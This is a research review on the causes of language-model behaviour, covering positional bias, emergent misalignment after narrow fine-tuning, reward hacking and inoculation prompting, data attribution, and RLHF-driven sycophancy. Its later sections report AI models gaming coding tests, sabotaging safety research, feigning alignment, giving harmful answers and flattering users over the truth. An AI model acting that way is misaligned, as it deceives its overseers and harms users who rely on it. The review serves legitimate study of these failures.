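Positional encodings might also contribute. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that many of them favour recent tokens by lowering a head's scores for distant ones. For five trained models with a simple distance penalty, including Falcon and BLOOM, they tried to predict each position's influence from only the causal mask, the penalty and the strength of mixing in each layer. Their error was between 0.02 and 0.15, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means all the influence is at the wrong end. Leaving out the residual connections raised the error to more than 0.6.

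This is good evidence that architecture shapes influence in trained models too. But Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the mixing strengths in those same trained models, so the prediction already reflects some effects of training. Chowdhury calls an earlier version of this argument partly circular for that reason. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval failures to future work.

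### The case for data

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a different paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to output only the last one to seven items.

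The bias depended on the task. Models trained on free recall recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the first item, so their preference for the beginning showed in the order of recall and not in accuracy. Models trained on running span favoured the end. Training the GPT-2 models on both tasks together made their accuracy on the full list U-shaped. Llama still recalled almost everything but now started from either end of the list. Filling in a missing part of a sequence, a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction, gave similar results.

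The preference for the end follows the data, since the combined task asks for the last items more often. But free recall asks for all items equally often, so the preference for the beginning must come from something else. To test whether it comes from reading in order, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads in order, strongly favoured the beginning. T5, an encoder-decoder transformer that reads the list in both directions, recalled items about equally well from every position and was equally likely to start anywhere. These results fit their explanation, but the two networks differ in much more than reading direction, so the comparison isn't a matched architecture swap.

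They also disrupted attention sinks in the trained models by randomly dropping attention in the layers with the strongest sinks. Accuracy on free recall fell across the whole list, most of all for the first item, while accuracy on running span hardly changed. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped accuracy curve entirely and did worse throughout, while Llama did worse only near the beginning. The disruption affected whole layers, so some of the harm could have come from damage to their other functions. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local harm, which partly answers this worry. The experiment supports the carrier claim that sinks help produce the preference for the beginning in these trained models, but it doesn't show why training produced that arrangement.

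Wu and colleagues varied both architecture and data in much smaller networks. Each network was given eight labelled items, then a query that matched at least one of them, and had to give the matching label. When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, the networks favoured early items, more strongly in deeper networks, and showed no U-shaped pattern. They then trained networks on data in which the matching item was always first, always in the middle, always last, or at either end with equal probability. Only the data that favoured both ends produced a U-shaped pattern.

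Even then, the network needed a positional encoding to learn to favour both ends, which it did with or without a causal mask. With a causal mask but no encoding, it learned to favour the beginning but not the end. In these networks, then, the causal mask alone was not enough to produce the U, and the network could learn a preference for both ends from the data without the mask.

Two studies of larger models changed only the training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on synthetic questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more short segments located anywhere in the text. This training largely removed the model's weakness in the middle. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the same weakness in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B shrank as the model trained on more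 long texts.

So the architecture doesn't make the weakness permanent. But being able to fix the weakness with data doesn't show that data caused it. The data explanation also depends on what positional biases natural language contains, which Wu and colleagues say remains unclear. Nobody can yet say whether ordinary training text favours both ends, as their artificial data did.

### Whether the accounts conflict

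Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the two sides measured different things. Chowdhury explains gradient influence in an untrained network, while Salvatore and colleagues explain which items a trained model recalls and in what order. A network could start with a bias towards both ends of the prompt and keep it because training does little to encourage use of the middle.

Researchers still disagree about whether the U-shaped bias in a trained model was there before training and survived it, or was created by the data. Chowdhury favours the first explanation because the U is present both before and after training. That comparison can't settle the matter, because data that favour both ends could produce the same shape in a network that started with no bias. A more informative test would be to train the same architecture on data that favour a different position and see whether the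 bias moves.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, did this with dense retrievers, which find documents by turning documents and search queries into vectors and comparing them. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models of varied design, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen3, separately on each of four sets of about 41,000 examples. The relevant information was at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another, at the end in a third, and spread evenly over the three positions in the fourth. This took 32 training runs, and each model's settings stayed the same across its four runs.

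All eight models favoured information in the positions their training data emphasised. For example, after training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 out of 1 on early information and 0.407 on the latest information. After training on endings, it scored 0.415 and 0.702. Training on evenly spread examples made the models much less sensitive to position.

These results make it unlikely that architecture alone fixes the direction of the bias. They don't show where a chatbot's bias comes from, because a retriever only matches documents to queries, and fine-tuning on examples selected by position probably biases a model much more strongly than ordinary text does. The models also differed in pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of architecture.

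### When "mostly architecture" means something

Whether it is meaningful to say that neglect of the middle is mostly due to architecture depends on how the causes combine. The table gives invented results for an experiment with two kinds of attention and two kinds of training data. It shows the percentage points of accuracy lost in the middle of the prompt in two possible worlds.

| Attention | Training data | World 1: the causes add | World 2: the causes interact |
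|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Both directions | Favours the ends | 4 | 0 |
| Causal | Balanced | 12 | 0 |
| Causal | Favours the ends | 16 | 16 |

In World 1, causal attention lowers the score by 12 points whichever data we use, and data that favour the ends lower it by 4 points whichever attention we use. A causal model trained on such data loses 16 points, so we can fairly attribute three quarters of the loss to architecture. Even here, the attribution is relative to the alternatives, which are bidirectional attention and balanced data.

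In World 2, changing the architecture would remove all 16 points, and so would changing the data. If we credited each cause with what its removal would save, we would have 32 points of credit for a 16-point loss. "Mostly architecture" is no more true than "mostly data". We can measure the interaction directly:

interaction = (both causes) − (architecture only) − (data only) + (neither)

This is 16 − 12 − 4 + 0 = 0 in World 1 and 16 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 16 in World 2.

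The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people each lay bricks to build a wall, we can count the bricks to see how much each contributed. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure their contributions this way, although both did necessary work. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), distinguishes asking how much each cause contributed from asking which one makes more difference, and the second question can have an answer even when the first doesn't.

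For instance, suppose the four results in the table had been 0, 2, 10 and 16. The causes would interact, so no percentage split between them would be correct. But switching to causal attention would raise the result by 10 or 14 points, depending on the data, while switching the data would raise it by only 2 or 6. Architecture would matter more in every comparison, so "mostly architecture" would be a reasonable summary.

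Researchers often use another percentage, the share of the variation between models that a cause explains, which depends on the models they compare. In World 1, suppose half of the models have causal attention and, independently, half have training data that favour the ends. Architecture then explains 90% of the variance. If 99% of models had causal attention, which is closer to the situation today, architecture would explain only 26%, although its effect would still be 12 points. If every developer trained on the same web text, data would explain none of the variation between models, even if changing the data would eliminate the problem.

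The evidence suggests that the effects of architecture and data interact rather than simply add up. Wu and colleagues' networks could learn a preference for the end of the input from the data only if they had a positional encoding. After training on balanced data, Salvatore and colleagues found a preference for the beginning in networks that read the input in order, but not in T5.

Yu and colleagues' results also include a two-by-two table. They measured sensitivity to position as the percentage by which a model's worst score fell short of its best.

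| Model | Trained on beginnings | Trained on endings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 28.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-2-medium | 59.2% | 43.1% |

Moving the relevant information from the beginning to the end of the training documents made BERT more sensitive to position and GPT-2 less sensitive. Which of the two datasets produces the more position-sensitive retriever therefore depends on the model.

### What a factorial experiment would look like

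A full factorial experiment trains a model for every combination of the suspected causes. Here it might compare two kinds of attention (causal, or in both directions over the prompt), three kinds of positional encoding (none, rotary, or a distance penalty), and five kinds of training data, with the needed facts at the start, in the middle, at the end, at both ends or spread evenly. That makes 30 combinations, or 90 runs with three random seeds each. Trying four learning rates for every combination would raise the total to 360. The full experiment is feasible only for small models, but a two-by-two version could be run on larger ones.

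The models would all start from random weights, which would avoid the differences in pretraining that complicate Yu and colleagues' comparison. They would also need equal numbers of parameters and training tokens. Researchers would measure accuracy and gradient influence at each position before, during and after training. They could then check whether the trained network fails at the same positions that had little influence before training, a link that neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues have tested.

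If causal models trained on facts spread evenly through the prompt still had a U-shaped accuracy curve, data that favour the ends would not be necessary for it. Causal attention would not be necessary if models that attend in both directions developed the same curve when their data favoured both ends. Causal models trained on facts in the middle might also eventually use them as well as other models do, but take longer to learn. That would fit Chowdhury's more cautious claim that the architecture makes the middle harder, but not impossible, to learn.

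Measuring the interaction between architecture and data takes four times as many runs as measuring the average effect of either one with the same precision. In a two-by-two design, the average effect of architecture is the mean of two differences, so it has the same standard error as the mean of one cell. The interaction is the difference between those two differences, so its standard error is twice as large. If the loss in the middle varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, nine runs per cell would estimate the average effect of architecture with a standard error of 1 point. The interaction would need 36 runs per cell, or 144 in all.

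## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning: training data as the cause

Recall tasks and copying snippets changed skills that the training data directly exercised, but some data can also change behaviour far from its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They named this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers don't want, here mostly by giving malicious or harmful answers. Such experiments start from the same weights and change only the data, so they avoid many problems of comparing separately designed models.

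### The same code with a different request

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant's answer contained a security flaw that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer summary because nobody chose those questions for their results.

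Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Teaching | Insecure code, for a class or another legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

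The secure dataset shows that fine-tuning on code doesn't cause broad misalignment by itself. The teaching dataset is more informative because it contains the same code as the insecure dataset. If the code alone were enough, both datasets would have caused broad misalignment, but only the insecure one did. The cause must therefore include how the code relates to the request.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from the intent behind the insecure code. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one for a security class probably isn't, and the model may generalise from the kind of character that would give such answers. The control is consistent with this, but in the teaching data the assistant also does what the user asked, and the prompt contains words that could cue the model when to write bad code.

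Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. So for GPT-4.1, the teaching requests largely confined the insecure code's effects to prompts that resembled the training data, rather than eliminating them. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

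Mixing in harmless data can hide the problem in a similar way. After being fine-tuned on examples that were 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that looked like code.

The contrast between the datasets depends on the model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both and found misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version, so the original ordering disappeared or reversed. The starting model also seems to matter for individual questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

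### How large an effect has to be

Misalignment rates of a few per cent are hard to interpret because they depend on how the answers are scored, which is usually done by a language model. In a position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored answers that models had already given. Changing the judge model and how it treated borderline scores moved the misalignment rate between 3.7% and 12.9%.

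Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless data also led to misaligned answers, 5.9% of the time for data about unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time for data with toilet-related themes. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data is therefore weak evidence that the harmfulness was responsible, since any unusual data might have had the same effect.

Larger effects with matched controls are more convincing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and personal finance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers to the same questions. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every subject. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than exaggerated ones.

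A language model had been instructed to write those incorrect answers, so their wording might have carried traces of the instruction that a fine-tuned model could pick up. To address this, the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes highly scored ones more likely. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and o3-mini also became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a full text, so copying another model's wording can't be the whole explanation.

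### Permission to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also reward bad behaviour by accident. A model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to make the program exit before the tests run, or return the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks also became misaligned more widely (summarised in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). The models sabotaged AI safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the researchers added a sentence to the training prompts that described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely did not appear.

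This technique, *inoculation prompting*, resembles the teaching control in that both keep the bad output and change its context. The Anthropic result shows that the effect is not confined to imitating a fixed set of answers. It also shows that learning to cheat isn't sufficient for broad misalignment, since what the model learns from cheating depends on how the prompt described it.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run, but those that learned to hack under a permission prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

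They then tested whether the message would work if the model learned it before the coding tasks. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. Llama came to express this view consistently, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no inoculation. Models trained on similar documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning did adopt that style, as intended, after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This remains a hypothesis because they tested only one model on one set of tasks. The experiment does show, however, that a model's stated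 view of its training doesn't reliably predict what that training will do.

A permission prompt might work because it changes what the cheating implies about the model's character, as in the teaching example, or because the model ties the behaviour to the prompt. An example from Britain's AI Security Institute illustrates the second explanation. The training answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompt says "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answers in English, still in capitals. The prompt accounts for the Spanish, so the model learns only the capitals as a general habit.

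If the second explanation is right, restoring the prompt should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they restored the prompt and asked unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. So at least some of the apparent prevention comes from making the behaviour depend on a cue.

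The technique is also unreliable. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Anthropic notes that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakens the effect.

### What models read about AI

Even before fine-tuning, models are trained on many stories about AI systems that deceive or rebel, because pretraining text contains them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. The second was trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI took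 the misaligned option, and in the other's it took the aligned one.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. For instance, the model might choose whether a successor should serve the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of the table but not those in the second.

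| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two models with added documents make the best comparison, because the documents were similar in amount and style and differed mainly in what the AI did. The models differed by 42 percentage points on scenarios the documents covered and by 34 on new ones. This is strong evidence that descriptions of AI in pretraining can change which action a model selects.

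The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. Tice and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% may therefore mean that the model was less able to tell the options apart, and scores did not rise on new scenarios. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence of harm from ordinary text. But the filter removed all kinds of discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that stories about misbehaviour in particular were the cause.

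All four models then received the same further training, on model conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra stories about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training, though they did not test this directly.

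Adding aligned documents only in the last 1% of training before the conversations gave a final rate of 15.2%, close to the 13.2% when they were present throughout. Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. Their test also had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), some other studies found that such effects survived later reinforcement learning, while others found that they tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

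Tice and colleagues also tested whether the aligned documents protected a model from emergent misalignment, and found that the documents did not. This fits Jose and Stastny's result. Documents can shift what a model does by default without controlling what it learns from a later batch of bad examples.

### Estimating what one example did

These experiments test groups of data that someone already suspected. *Data attribution* tries to find the responsible examples without a suspect. The basic definition uses retraining. For a training set D and a part of it S,

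effect of S = (behaviour after training on D) − (behaviour after training on D without S)

When S is a single example, this is its leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example would take one training run per example, and each run would need repeating with different random seeds, because random choices during training can change a model more than removing one example does. To measure the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for 2,550 runs in all.

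*Influence functions* approximate the answer from a single trained model. The influence of training example z on a test item q is

influence = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L(z) gives how quickly the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. H⁻¹ ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the weights would move if z counted for slightly less. Its product with ∇L(q) gives how much that movement would raise the loss on q, so a positive influence means that z helped lower the loss on q.

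Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training examples, the gradient is 3 for z and 2 for q, and the curvature is 4. Removing z moves the weight by 3 / (4 × 1,000) = 0.00075, which raises the loss on q by 2 × 0.00075 = 0.0015. The formula gives 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5, which is this increase before division by 1,000.

The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Large networks usually meet neither condition. H is also too big to use directly. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler.

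Researchers usually predict the effect of removing many examples by adding up their individual influences, and a common test compares these sums with the results of retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a version with 100 models, each trained on a different random half of the data, and measures the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. But a random half still contains some examples of every common kind, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of removing a whole kind, which is what most claims about data concern.

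In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or connected the two halves of a fact. They kept the test items that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each item came from the removed group.

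| What the model had to learn | Best share from the removed group |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

A standard text search that only matches words found the right sentences every time for "himself". It did as well as the best influence method for questions, but worse on the rest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the same search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

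A low score in this test doesn't always mean the estimate was wrong. "The boy hurt his knee" was not in the removed group, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have contributed, but the experiment can't show which, because Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without them. An influence score is best used to choose what to remove next, as it was in the work on LaTeX and induction heads.

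### Data whose effects do not add up

Adding influences together assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. This assumption can fail badly, but *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that it makes the most important group easy to search for, since one can take the examples with the highest individual scores.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless data can make harmful data more effective. In their simplest case, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, using some images that had both a small visual mark and the wrong label. The trained network gave that wrong label to 9.8% of marked test images of other digits. When they added correctly labelled, unmarked images of the digits they had mislabelled to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly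 labelled images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the quantity of data did not cause the rise.

They propose that the first training set was ambiguous. The mark always appeared with certain digits, so the network could attribute the wrong label to the digits' shapes. The added images showed the same shapes with correct labels, which left the mark as the only good predictor of the wrong label. Adding harmless images therefore changed what the network learned from the mislabelled ones.

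Clarke and colleagues found something similar with reward hacking. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reward-hacking examples with a permission prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. Replacing most of these examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal prompt, raised the rate under the permission prompt to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt stayed close to where it had started. These are the highest rates during each run, which overstates them somewhat, but both datasets were measured the same way.

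Credit can't be meaningfully divided between the harmful and harmless examples here, for the same reason that it couldn't be divided when architecture and data interacted. The retraining definition still works if one states what else was in the training set. A safety check that examines each example separately, or trains only on the suspicious ones, could miss a harmful dataset.

### A direction inside the model

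The training data explain why a fine-tuned model became misaligned, but not what inside the model produces the misaligned answers. Several teams have found directions in the residual stream that produce them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for directions that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. They called the strongest one a "toxic persona" direction. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

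In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this with four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Weakening a direction in a misaligned Gemma 2 model cut the rate to about 1%. Randomly chosen directions that had also become more active almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect was specific. But only about a fifth of the team's candidate directions worked.

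To connect the direction back to data, they then searched a million web documents for those that activated it most strongly, many of which were about villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts, tidied into questions and answers, did not reliably make models misaligned. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. So a text can strongly activate the direction that carries a behaviour without being able to teach that behaviour. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of the model-written wording.

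Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and extracted a few directions that distinguished the two. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

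This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the model already had, which would make pretraining or another earlier stage part of the origin. It is less clear that the directions cause the spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice, leaving it with nothing to generalise.

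## Flattery: the training objective as the cause

People often blame a model's flattery more on how developers scored its answers during training than on the text it learned from. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear when it should correct or challenge them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When a user expressed doubt about its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

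The training method usually suspected of causing flattery is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. If people prefer answers that agree with them, either method could teach a model to flatter.

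### Correlations and preference data

The earliest evidence was correlational. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models questions from users who had first described themselves and their views. Larger models sided with the user more often. But models sided with the user about as often whether they had a lot of RLHF, a little or none, so this result doesn't point to feedback as the cause.

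Sharma and colleagues examined the feedback itself by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though any single feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

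However, agreeing with the user is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the cases by whether the user's claim was valid. Each figure in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
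|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (the data Sharma and colleagues used) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Of the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, only Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, strongly favours agreement with invalid moral claims. Human preferences therefore don't have one bias that every model inherits. Even a biased dataset shows only what training might reward, and the researchers did not train models on these data.

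### Checking the model before any feedback

If RLHF introduces sycophancy, models should show little of it beforehand. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of their three tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third covers personal advice, including how often the model validates the user or avoids giving direct guidance.

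| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
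| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't begin with preference training, at least in these models.

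The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training, though. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, which rose from 84.8% at the end of SFT to 92.0%. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, the excess rose from 34.8 to 42.0 points, so only 83% of it was there by the end of SFT. The base model already had an excess of 22.1 points, over half of the excess after SFT. The high base scores for abandoning correct answers are also hard to interpret, because a base model that answers inconsistently could change its answer without deferring to anyone.

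The largest later increase came from OLMo 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking whether answers are correct. The model's opinion score rose by 11.7 points in that stage. So reinforcement learning can increase sycophancy on some measures even when human preferences don't supply the reward.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the responsible data. They found a direction in each model's activations that could make its answers more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. On average, SFT and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This is limited evidence that SFT was responsible, because preference training learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and the preferred ones activated the direction more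 in all three models. Many of the SFT answers also came from other models that had gone through preference training, so human feedback could still have contributed indirectly.

### How optimisation can amplify a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward increases agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the result is

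new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model agrees with the false belief with probability p, the agreement rate changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger.

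Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Training raises the agreement rate to 40%. If the rewards were reversed, the rate would fall to 8%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, and one that never agrees stays at zero. In this account, RLHF amplifies behaviour the model already shows, so it could still have made sycophancy worse even if the model was sycophantic before feedback.

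The reward model's bias comes from the people comparing answers, but counting their votes isn't enough to find it. In the standard reward model, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs, each with an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In nine pairs, 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer, so its reward is 0.41 higher. In the tenth, 99% prefer the correction, so the agreeing answer's reward is 4.6 lower. On average, the agreeing answer's reward is about 0.09 lower, so the reward slightly favours correction even though most people preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

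These results assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The link between the average reward and the direction of the change also holds only for weak optimisation, because under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

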